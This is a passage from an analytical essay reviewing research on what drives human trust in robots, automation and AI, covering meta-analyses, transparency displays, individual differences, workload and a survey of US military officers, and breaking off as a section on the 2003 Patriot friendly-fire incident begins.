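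A standard formula shows how large the distortion can be. Let r be the correlation in the whole population, and let u be the spread of the personal trait in the sample as a fraction of its spread in the population. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the sample will be

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Suppose a trait correlates with trust at 0.30 in the population, but a study's participants vary only half as much on that trait as people in general (u = 0.5). The correlation in the study will then be about 0.16, and the trait's apparent share of the variation in trust will fall from 9% to about 2.4%.

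By the same formula, restriction of range alone would shrink a true correlation of 0.34, the figure for performance, to the 0.09 that Hancock and colleagues found for human factors only if the participants varied about a quarter as much as the population. Undergraduates in a study may vary that little in age, but they presumably differ about as much as anyone else in their general tendency to trust. The objection is therefore a good reason to think that the 2011 figure for human factors is too low, but a weaker reason to think that human factors matter as much as performance.

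Experiments can also make performance look more important than it is in ordinary use, by testing a wider range of reliability than workplaces encounter. If the robots a workplace might buy vary only half as much in reliability as those in the experiments, the correlation of 0.34 falls to about 0.18, and reliability accounts for about 3% of the variation in trust rather than 12%. The larger figure is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to fix a fault that spoils four jobs in ten, because the repair would change reliability a lot. A manager choosing between two proven robots for a varied workforce may find that differences among the workers affect trust more than the choice of robot does.

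### Later meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the work on robots to automation of all kinds. It used 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. In the correlations, trust was still much more strongly related to the machine's characteristics than to the person's (0.41 against 0.16). But in the comparisons between groups, the two had almost equal effects (g = 0.53 and 0.49, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples).

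Restriction of range could produce this pattern. A correlation depends on the mix of people who happen to take part, whereas researchers who compare groups can choose people who differ, such as novices and experts, which makes the effects of personal differences easier to detect. The pattern could also have arisen because the comparisons and the correlations covered different human factors. In either case, the 2016 results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the person hardly matters.

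Two later meta-analyses co-written by Hancock found effects in all three categories. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 65 articles on AI, including chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. It found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The individual predictors included both reliability and anthropomorphism, the degree to which a machine looks or acts human. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2011 work and found that human and contextual factors, as well as robot factors, had significant effects on trust.

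| Meta-analysis | Measure | Machine | Person | Environment or context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 (robots) | r | 0.24 (performance 0.34, attributes 0.03) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 (robots) | d | 0.67 (performance 0.71, attributes 0.47) | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Schaefer and colleagues, 2016 (automation) | r | 0.41 | 0.16 | Too few studies |
| Schaefer and colleagues, 2016 (automation) | g | 0.53 | 0.49 | Too few studies |
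| Kaplan and colleagues, 2021 (AI) | Significance | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| *Evolving Trust in Robots*, 2021 | Significance | Significant | Significant | Significant |

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), which proposes a framework for managing trust in AI partners, treats the contrast between 2011 and 2021 as a real shift. On this reading, the causes of trust change as people move from automation and robots to AI, and may change again with AI built to collaborate. This is possible, but the contrast is weak evidence for it, because statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of an effect. The 2011 correlation of 0.09 for human factors came from 727 people. The same correlation in a single sample of 3,000 would have a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.13 and would easily be significant. The causes of trust may therefore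 have stayed the same while researchers gathered enough data to detect the effect of human factors.

The newer work hasn't removed restriction of range either. In *Trust in AI*, slides for a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) lists the inclusion rules for the meta-analysis of trust in AI. These rules excluded samples of medical patients and of people under 18, which narrows the range of people further. Hancock considers reliability still critical to trust in AI but calls the rigorous research "threadbare", with teams and context perhaps the most neglected subjects. The literature has since grown. In *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) draws on 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI and examines whether the results depend on how researchers measured trust or on whether the AI had a body.

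The evidence supports a modest version of the performance view. Reliability raises trust in robots, automation and AI, and in the correlational studies the machine's features matter more than the user's. But the large gap between the two in 2011 almost disappeared in the 2016 group comparisons, and human-like features also affect trust. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of the factors they identified have no bearing on how well the AI performs. They suggest that designers could use their findings to build systems that raise or lower trust as needed. Hancock warns in the slides that the same knowledge could raise trust "even in malevolent systems".

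### A robot that shows its reasoning

Good performance can earn trust only if people recognise it. Many designers therefore try to make machines transparent, so that users can see what a machine is doing and why. A US military research programme tested this approach with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot. It chooses its own actions, such as moving forward, taking cover or going around an obstacle, by weighing aims such as saving time and fuel.

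Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the robot while also watching a virtual environment for threats. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display, which presented most of the information as icons that people could read at a glance. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this and related projects, describes what each version added:

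- The basic display showed the robot's location, goal, resources and surroundings, and what it took its human squad mates to be doing.
- The next version added the main motive behind its current action, such as saving time.
- A fuller version added predictions, such as when the robot would arrive and how much of its resources it would use.
- The fullest version also marked how uncertain the robot's information was, with a halo around some of the icons.

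Participants understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its next actions better when they saw its predictions than when they saw only its situation and motive. They also trusted it significantly more with the predictions than with either of the simpler displays. The choice of display accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust ratings. The additional information did not increase their mental workload.

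Adding information about the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. Trust fell slightly, although the drop was small enough to be chance. Other experiments have found that people work better with machines that display their uncertainty, and consider them more trustworthy. The 2018 review suggests that people may trust a less reliable machine more once they see that it can detect its own limits. The uncertainty information, shown as a halo around an icon, may not have helped the participants watching the robotic mule. Their task was to keep track of the robot while looking out for threats, and the halo may not have changed what they should do.

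These results show that transparency can raise trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. If a robot makes no mistakes, any increase in trust makes that trust more accurate, so a display that only made the robot look clever would do as well as one that helped people judge it. To tell these displays apart, researchers need to test them with a robot that is sometimes wrong.

### Why the display did not offset errors

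Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) tested such a robot in the project's final experiment. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a robot travel along a training course and respond to events. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing. In every trial, the robot explained its action, its reason and the expected outcome. In some trials, it also shared the underlying logic of its decision.

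People who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable in future, whether or not it showed this extra reasoning. They also considered it less likeable, intelligent and safe. The Army Research Laboratory's account of the findings, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), reports that showing more reasoning did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

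Even when the robot explains an error, the observer still has evidence that it made one. For example, the robot might take cover because it has mistaken a harmless noise for gunfire. Its display can show that taking cover was a sensible response to gunfire, but the observer can see that the soldiers have not reacted. She now knows why the robot was wrong, but she has no reason to think that it will hear better next time. She may even trust it less, because the explanation shows that it can't tell the two sounds apart. When the robot collects information, the results are harder to check by watching it, so its reasoning may show her something that its behaviour does not.

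The experiment compared a robot that explained itself fairly fully with one that explained itself in more detail. No one saw a robot that gave no explanations, so the experiment does not show that explanations are useless after errors. It also does not show whether lower trust was a mistake. A robot that misreads its surroundings deserves less trust, so a display that cancelled the effect of the errors would have made participants' trust less well calibrated. Participants' ratings recovered only slowly even when no further errors followed, which raises separate questions about how people learn from experience with a machine.

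Other research also suggests that explanations matter less than reliability. Konaev and colleagues describe a study in which a person and a robot carried out reconnaissance missions together. When the robot was highly capable and reliable, its explanations had no significant effect on trust. Someone who sees a robot keep getting things right may have little need for its explanations. However, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) mention studies in which explanations written by hand helped maintain trust in systems that were not fully reliable. Konaev and colleagues conclude only that reliability may matter more than explanation, and call for more research on how the two interact.

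### Whether explanations improve calibration

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much users trusted it. They selected 90 studies from 1,305 search records published between 2017 and 2024. Most of the evidence concerns AI that does not generate text or images. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, while the other 30 used interviews, observation and similar methods, whose results are difficult to put on a common numerical scale.

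Even a precise correlation would not show whether explanations help people decide when to trust. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user who sees no explanations accepts 70% of each.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 |
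| Informative explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation makes all advice sound better, while the informative one helps the user reject most of the wrong advice by exposing weak reasoning. The user accepts the same amount of good advice with either explanation, but accepts ten more wrong recommendations with the persuasive one. A researcher who measured only the increase in trust or acceptance would prefer the worse explanation. To measure calibration, the researcher has to record the user's responses to right and wrong advice separately.

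Experiments on human performance provide some evidence that transparency can be informative. The 2018 review of the squad member project describes one in which people classified targets with help from an automated system. When the system showed how accurate and uncertain its sensors were, people trusted it more and classified more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. In another experiment, with software that recommended plans, both trust and performance improved as the software revealed more, without extra workload. Better performance suggests that people used the information to make better decisions rather than just feeling reassured. This evidence is indirect, because performance can also improve if people follow generally good advice more often.

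Atf and Lewis worry about the opposite outcome, that explanations can lead people to rely on incorrect information. They see a sign of this in a study by Ayoub and colleagues, in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. But participants were judging a model's predictions, so the additional trust was well placed if the model had correctly labelled those claims as false. The study would support the worry only if explanations had also raised trust in the model's mistakes.

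With large language models, the explanation may be wrong. Atf and Lewis cite research showing that the step-by-step reasoning these models write before an answer does not always reflect how they produced it. A user who finds the reasoning sound may then trust the answer because of steps that played no part in producing it. For this reason, Yu treats the accuracy of the information an AI system provides as a separate part of transparency, alongside how much the system discloses, how clear the information is and how well it suits the recipient. A system can disclose a lot of information clearly and still mislead its users.

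Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which researchers and residents built a digital tool that showed people their carbon footprints. Users appreciated the detailed explanation of the data and calculations, but it did little to change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit. In Lee and See's terms, they based their trust more on the tool's purpose than on its process or performance. This is a problem for the view that performance matters most, because a company could build an equally accurate tool, explain it equally well and still earn less trust.

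### Building trust into the system

Defence researchers prefer to improve the machine, and often plan to "build trust into the system". According to Konaev and colleagues, developers do this by asking users which features would give them confidence in a machine and including those features in its original requirements, so that later tests can confirm the machine has them.

This approach gives engineers something definite to build, and it aims to make machines trustworthy rather than just make them look trustworthy. But it can require engineers to choose between features that both support trust, such as accuracy and ease of explanation. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues noted that AI methods with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, had generally been less accurate than deep learning, whose workings are harder to explain. If performance matters most, designers should usually choose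 accuracy. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to ease this conflict by developing accurate models that users could also understand.

Konaev and colleagues regard the engineering approach as "necessary, but not sufficient". They quote a 2017 Center for Naval Analyses report, which argues that trust "is not an innate trait of the system" but depends on how an operator perceives the system's behaviour. A machine can therefore meet every requirement without its operator trusting it.

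The claim that good performance is not sufficient for trust is easier to defend than the claim that it is necessary. SWORD was fully operational and still went unused, although its unexpected movements gave soldiers a fair reason to reject it. Good performance is necessary for trust to be deserved, but people can trust a machine that performs badly. The operators of the Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003 trusted a system that could not reliably tell aircraft from missiles.

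Better performance can also create a calibration problem. The 2018 review notes that highly reliable systems can encourage automation bias. In one line of experiments it describes, a software agent helped people manage a team of robots. The agent made their work easier and improved their performance, but they became complacent when it was highly autonomous. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to look for them and are more likely to miss those that remain.

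Machines that keep learning after delivery are even harder to certify. Konaev and colleagues cite Heather Roff and David Danks, who argue that adaptation, usually an advantage, can undermine trust because the machine may change in ways its teammates do not expect or understand. An update might improve a drone's average performance but make its behaviour harder for its pilot to predict. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which develops AI for dogfights, deals with part of this problem by involving pilots during development, so that they learn what the machine can do while engineers improve it. Instructor pilots watch the software fight in simulation. Once they consider it trustworthy in simple, predictable conditions, the engagements become harder and more realistic, and eventually move to full-scale aircraft.

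## The view that trust begins with the person

Many psychologists expect two people who watch the same machine do the same things to trust it differently, because people differ in how readily they trust, what they expect of machines and what they learned in training. If these differences are large, the average effect of reliability on trust may be accurate for very few people.

For *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (2016), Pak, Rovira and colleagues asked 146 people to read 16 short stories about everyday technology and to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the main character should trust it. In one story, a woman's pacemaker adjusts to her activity for six months without problems. In another, a rancher's weather radio is supposed to warn him of storms within 15 miles but sounds the alarm for one over 500 miles away. The readers were civilian students, cadets at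 the US Military Academy at West Point, and older adults with an average age of about 70.

| Readers | Trust in reliable technology | Trust in unreliable technology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | −0.3 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

The average difference of 0.8 points is consistent with the meta-analyses, in which reliability raises trust. But the students account for almost all of it. The small differences among cadets and older adults could easily be due to chance.

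The study has two weaknesses. The readers judged whether someone else should trust a machine and never used one themselves. The reliable and unreliable stories also involved different devices, so the ratings partly reflect what each group thought of those devices. Older adults, for instance, rated technology in cars at 6.3 but health technology at 3.8. Even so, the results show how an average can hide differences between people. A general questionnaire would not have revealed these differences either, because the three groups scored almost the same on a standard measure of complacency about automation.

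### A general tendency to trust

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* measured dispositional trust, or propensity to trust, with six items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high" and a separate set about trusting other people. Dispositional trust matters less as people gain experience with a machine.

One objection to this view is that personal differences may matter only when someone first uses a machine, which would make them of little interest to an employer whose staff will use it every day. Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen examined this in a 2008 experiment in which about 250 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons and could get help from an automatic screener. They separated the dispositional trust that people brought to the task from the history-based trust that came from using the screener.

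In *Do you still trust me?*, Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues found that dispositional trust affected how trustworthy the automation seemed before people used it but not after long exposure. By then, people could probably judge the automation by its record. In *Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in an autonomous robot, extraversion was also related to trust mainly early in the interaction.

Gibson and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2020, complicates this account. In each of six rounds, 49 students lent real money to a partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes to earn more. The partner was either a person or a small humanoid robot. Each time, the partner promised to repay the loan along with half of the earnings. The partner kept this promise in the first three rounds, paid back less than promised in the next two, and kept the promise again in the last. The researchers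 had recorded everything in advance, so all participants saw the same behaviour.

Trust fell by about 1.06 points after the first broken promise, but the fall was about 0.54 points smaller for each additional point on a scale of propensity to trust. Someone one point above average on that scale would therefore have lost about half as much trust. However, the scale did not significantly predict trust after the first round, when a general tendency should matter most. Perhaps disposition also matters when a partner's behaviour becomes ambiguous, because a trusting person may be more likely than a suspicious one to see a broken promise as a lapse rather than a sign of bad character.

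Gibson and colleagues point out that this may stop people from giving up on a useful machine after one or two mistakes, but may also lead them to keep trusting a machine when that trust is no longer warranted.

The finding is fragile, however. The estimate of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.05. The researchers tested 21 possible effects of the partner and the participant on trust, so they could expect about one significant result by chance, and they found two. A second questionnaire on the general tendency to trust showed no effect. Both questionnaires were about trusting people rather than machines.

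A person's propensity to trust might also have a lasting effect through first impressions. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in a service robot, set out to test this idea and cites earlier work that linked propensity to both initial trust and trust during use. Suppose that one additional point of propensity raises initial trust by 0.5 points, and that each point of initial trust raises later trust by 0.4. Propensity then raises later trust by 0.2 points (0.5 × 0.4), a smaller effect than on initial trust. A researcher who compared only people with the same initial trust would miss this effect.

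The effect of disposition therefore probably weakens with experience, but there is no good evidence that it disappears. Neither experiment followed people through months of daily work with a machine.

### Personality and the expectation of perfection

Personality seems to affect people's stated trust in automation more than their use of it. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, studied people who made medical screening decisions and could use automated help. She measured many traits, including the main dimensions of personality, willingness to take risks and desire for control. Some of these traits predicted trust, but they did not significantly predict whether people used the automation. An employer who chose staff by personality test might therefore get people who say they trust a machine more but use it no differently from others.

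Another trait is the belief that machines are nearly perfect, which researchers call the perfect automation schema. It combines high expectations with all-or-nothing thinking, in which one mistake makes a system useless. In theory, someone who thinks this way will trust a new machine a great deal and then abruptly lose that trust when it fails.

Gibson and colleagues' results offer an indirect test. If participants had expected the robot to be perfect, their trust in it should have fallen more steeply than their trust in the human partner, but Gibson and colleagues found no significant difference. However, the experimenters had told participants that the robot was designed to preserve itself, which gave them a reason to expect selfish behaviour. A robot that keeps money it promised to return also hasn't made a mistake in the ordinary sense. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people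 react when, for example, a navigation system they thought infallible sends them the wrong way.

### Age and generation

Pak and colleagues found that older adults trusted technology slightly more than students did, although people often assume the reverse. The average ratings were 5.0 and 4.6, a gap of about a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation. The gap depended on how reliable the technology was. Students trusted the reliable technology more than older adults did, and the unreliable technology much less.

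Researchers usually attribute older people's greater trust to a decline in working memory, which makes a machine's errors harder to notice. But the cadets, whose average age was under 20, were just as insensitive to reliability. Memory also seems an unlikely explanation when people only have to read a short story that describes the error. There is little other evidence, since only 8 of the 127 experiments in Hoff and Bashir's review examined ageing.

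A single survey also can't show whether such a difference comes from age or from generation. Pak and colleagues' older adults were born in the mid-1940s and the students in the late 1990s, so the two groups differ in both. Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 20-year-olds rate their trust in AI at 6 out of 7 and 60-year-olds rate theirs at 4. When those 20-year-olds reach 60 in 2066, their rating will have fallen to about 4 if trust declines with age, but will still be 6 if trust depends on growing up with computers.

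Researchers can learn more by following the same people for decades or by repeating the survey with new samples. But events such as a serious accident can change everyone's trust at once. Because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, no statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, generation and current events without an extra assumption.

The distinction matters to armed forces, which want to know whether today's cadets will trust AI when they are generals. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Paul Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke about the research, Lushenko says that cadets "can be trained to trust and support"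 what the researchers call minotaur warfare, in which AI directs people. He says their trust in it can become similar to their trust in AI used for strategic decisions. If cadets need this training, growing up with digital technology is not enough to make them trust such systems.

Lushenko contrasts the cadets with senior officers, who he says have learned to support AI capabilities they do not trust because military leaders regard the technology as decisive. His survey of nearly 100 senior officers, described in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), found that their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and how it was regulated. A gap between cadets and senior officers would be hard to attribute to age, because the two groups also differ in rank, responsibility and experience of war.

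Even if younger soldiers did trust AI more, they would not necessarily understand it better. Sparrow argues in the podcast that people who grew up with a technology may be at ease with it because they have learned that the old fears were groundless, or because the fears were right and they have stopped noticing the harm. He concludes that commanders should take young people's attitudes into account without simply deferring to them.

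### Training and expertise

Comparing cadets with students of about the same age largely controls for age and generation. In Pak and colleagues' study, cadets trusted technology that gives information far more than technology that makes decisions or acts on them (5.8 against 3.5), while students trusted the two almost equally (4.5 against 4.6). Cadets' ratings differed most for health technology, where they rated devices that inform at 6.2 and devices that decide at 2.7.

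Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets may distrust automated decisions because they have trained with combat systems whose errors can have grave consequences. They had expected military discipline to make cadets more trusting overall, but it did not. Training is only one possible explanation. The cadets chose a military career and the academy selected them, so they may have differed from other students before they arrived.

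The same doubt applies to a West Point experiment on identifying aircraft, in which cadets' trust in an algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official now at the University of Pennsylvania, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole. Researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different courses to isolate the effect of training. Cadets are also not yet experts, so neither comparison shows how people with years of experience on one system differ from beginners.

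### National differences

Public surveys have found much larger gaps between countries than Pak and colleagues found between age groups. In the global survey that Konaev and colleagues cited, 70% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. But in a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries about their attitudes to robots, and the Americans were the most positive.

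Both findings can be correct because people were asked different questions. Someone who is asked whether they trust AI has to decide which AI, doing what and for whom. One person might think of an app that translates menus, and another of software that rejects insurance claims. Their answers may also reflect what they think of the companies and governments that use AI. Bartneck and colleagues instead asked how people felt about interacting with robots, about robots' influence on society and about robots that show emotions. An American who would happily keep a robot pet might still distrust the companies that develop AI.

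The samples also differed. Bartneck and colleagues recruited about half of their participants through online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. These participants hardly represent the general public of any country.

The 70% and 25% are also too old to describe opinion in 2026, since they predate the spread of AI chatbots. Defense One reported in May 2026 that some technologists and leaders see Americans' declining trust in AI, compared with trust in China, as a national security concern. This implies that a gap remains but doesn't show how wide it is. Lower trust is a disadvantage only if the AI deserves more trust than Americans give it.

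Nationality is also a poor guide to individuals. Going by the older survey, a manager who assumed that every American on a team distrusted AI would be wrong about one in four of them. Neither study shows how Chinese and American operators would behave with the same machine. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same task and machine, and record when each group followed the machine's advice.

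### Four groups of drivers

People differ in several ways at once, so studying one trait at a time may miss patterns. Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) looked for such patterns in *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. Participants in a driving simulator followed another vehicle for about 12 minutes at a time while pressing buttons to classify pedestrians. They drove once without automation and four times with it. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and it worked either well or badly. The drivers chose when to use it.

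The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the 19 people with complete data into groups based on their age, personality and response to uncertainty, as well as their initial trust, stress and workload.

| Group | Typical member | Reaction to the automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (six people) | Older than the others, outgoing, open to new things | Trusted good automation more and reacted less to bad automation |
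| 2 (six people) | Average in most respects, but anxious about uncertainty | Felt more stress with any automation and lost trust when full automation worked badly |
| 3 (three people) | Agreeable and less conscientious | Felt less stress with automation and trusted it more when it worked well, but lost trust when full automation worked badly |
| 4 (four people) | Younger than the others, neurotic, not keen on change | Lost trust when automation worked badly and was generally negative about it |

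Neubauer and colleagues judged that the first group tended to trust the automation too much and the second too little, while the third had the best-calibrated trust. They concluded that measures to correct trust, such as changing what a display shows, may be unnecessary for some people and may need to differ between groups.

One display might not suit everyone. Anna expected 95% accuracy and Ben expected 60% from a system that was right in 80% of cases. Their average expectation was 77.5%, so a designer who looked only at the average would see almost nothing to correct. A reassuring display that raised both expectations by five percentage points would bring Ben a little closer to the truth but lead Anna to expect 100% accuracy. A display that emphasised the system's mistakes would help Anna but make Ben's distrust worse.

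The study also recorded the drivers' faces. The first group was the most expressive, probably because its members were the most extroverted, while the well-calibrated third group showed relatively little expression. A car that estimated trust from a driver's face would therefore have to account for how expressive that driver usually is.

These four groups are too small to represent drivers in general. The model sorted 19 people on about a dozen measures, and one group had only three members. The groups' reactions to reliability differed significantly on one trust questionnaire but not quite on the other. The researchers also used initial trust both to form the groups and as the starting point for measuring change. Someone who by chance gives an unusually low rating at first will tend to give a higher one next time, whatever the machine does, which could create some of the differences between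 groups. The group descriptions are also somewhat inconsistent, because the third group scored very low on a scale of "cognitive uncertainty" and the fourth scored highest, yet the researchers took both results as signs of a preference for predictability.

Larger studies have also found distinct patterns, but not the same ones. In *Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) put 70 people in a driving simulator and identified three groups, which they called confident copilots, myopic pragmatists and reluctant automators. *Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations* reports five patterns of reaction among 74 participants who answered emails while an automated car drove them uncomfortably fast towards a stationary truck at the end of a traffic jam. The number of types seems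 to depend on what researchers measure and what happens during the drive, so designing displays for a fixed set of personalities would be a mistake.

In the traffic jam experiment, about 9% of participants showed a pattern that the researchers labelled "not noticed". A message to reassure nervous passengers would not help them, and if they had to take over, the car would first have to get their attention. Designers may do better to respond to such behaviour as it happens than to predict it from a questionnaire, especially because the traits Hass measured predicted people's trust but not their use of the machine.

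## The view that the situation and the organisation shape trust

A person's trust in a machine may change within minutes, even though her traits hardly change from one day to the next. She may trust it differently when she is short of time, when a mistake could kill someone, or when a commander has ordered her not to interfere with it. Researchers who stress these causes study the task and the organisation as well as the operator. Their view has practical appeal because an employer can change workloads, rules and training more easily than personalities.

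Soldiers' opinions of drones suggest that trust can depend on the situation. Lushenko cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of people responsible for coordinating air support with ground troops. Respondents preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the findings, but if the findings are right, how acceptable the same drone is can depend on whether troops are under fire.

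### Workload and perceived risk

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports an experiment on how people choose between conflicting advice from a machine and a person. It introduces the experiment with the 2002 mid-air collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems had told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but the second ignored the system and obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

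The researchers asked 126 students, with an average age of 19, to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity pointed to one route, but an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. The students then rated their trust in the map and in the officer, how demanding the task had been and how risky the situation seemed.

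Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (β = −0.25). β is the change in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in a factor when the other measured factors stay the same. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (β = 0.23), but their trust in the map was not significantly different. The students' general tendency to trust predicted their trust more strongly than workload or perceived risk did (β = 0.33 for the map and 0.50 for the officer).

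These results are weaker evidence about situations than they seem. All the students faced the same task, so the experiment compared those who found it hard with those who found it easy. Distrust may also have caused the workload, because a student who doubts the map has more to think about. The workload questionnaire was poor as well. Its items scored 0.49 for consistency, perhaps because one asked about physical effort in a task that students did with a mouse. The trust questionnaires scored at least 0.87 on the same measure. The sample was also small for estimating relationships of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of workload runs from roughly −0.4 to −0.1, which covers both a weak relationship and a fairly strong one.

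Two earlier studies that Pearson and colleagues describe suggest the opposite. Lyons and Stokes deliberately varied the risk in a similar task and found that people relied more on the automation when the risk was higher. But they tested only 40 people, and the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent. Biros, Daly and Gunsch found that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher.

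The findings may conflict partly because the earlier studies measured reliance, while Pearson and colleagues measured trust. They suggest that busy people withhold trust because they have little attention left for judging whether a machine deserves it. But busy people also have little attention left for doing the work themselves, so a heavy workload could lower their trust in a machine and still make them rely on it more. For example, a nurse with 20 patients may doubt a program that ranks them by urgency but follow its ranking anyway, because checking every patient would take an hour.

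### An experiment with senior officers

Pearson and colleagues measured only a few factors, but a real decision may involve many at once. Lushenko examined nine factors in a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario and ask people to rate each version.

In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful enemy. A computer randomly selected the technology's platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision and degree of human control. It also varied the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation of the technology and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated their trust in the technology in nine scenarios, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5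 (strong trust), which produced more than 800 ratings.

Selecting the features at random makes it possible to measure the effect of each one separately. For example, scenarios with maximum precision have, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and rules as those with moderate precision, so any difference between their average ratings must come from precision or chance.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4 became 0.75. The values marked "about" in this table follow from the differences he reports between levels.

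| Feature | Level with higher trust | Level with lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum: 0.70 | Moderate: 0.59 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence: 0.68 | Strikes: about 0.61 |
| Control | Shared by human and machine: 0.68 | Fully autonomous: 0.59 |
| Civilian deaths | 0 to 2: about 0.78 | Highest number: 0.47 |
| Contribution to the mission | High: 0.67 | Medium: about 0.62 |
| Regulation | International: 0.67 | None: about 0.58 |

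The difference between maximum and moderate precision was less than half a point on the original five-point scale (3.8 against about 3.4). Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes, but they also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Neither the platform nor the identity of the other country made a clear difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

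Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but this partly reflects the range of deaths Lushenko chose. One officer's comment suggests that the highest level was 1,000 to 2,000 deaths. If the highest level had been 20, the drop in trust would probably have been much smaller. The experiment therefore can't show that officers care roughly three times as much about civilians as about precision.

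Only some of the results support the view that the situation matters. Precision is a feature of the machine, so its effect is further evidence that performance matters. Human control could support either view, since an engineer can build it in or a commander can order it. The clearest evidence that the situation matters is that purpose and regulation each changed trust by about a third of a point on the five-point scale. But the effect of regulation may also depend partly on the machine, because officers may have assumed that a regulated system had passed stricter tests.

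Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but the officers trusted AI under US regulation almost as much (0.66 against 0.67). The results are better evidence that officers want some outside oversight than that they want it to be international.

It is also doubtful whether the ratings measured trust in Lee and See's sense, which requires uncertainty, because the officers already knew how many civilians the technology had killed and how much it had helped the mission. An officer who gave a low rating after reading about 1,000 civilian deaths may have been expressing moral disapproval rather than doubt about how the machine would perform.

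Lushenko's conclusions concern AI that helps leaders decide strategy, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers surveyed read about a military technology already in use in a war. *Trust but verify* had described the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the results are more informative about weapons and surveillance systems than about an AI adviser to a president.

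The war college officers were a convenience sample, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He also gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept low precision when the technology contributed a lot to the mission. The effect of a situation on trust may therefore depend on who is in it.

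### How a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet

The crews who shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, 2003 were under a kind of pressure that surveys don't measure. Details in the official investigations and a specialist's account complicate Konaev and colleagues' explanation of the case.

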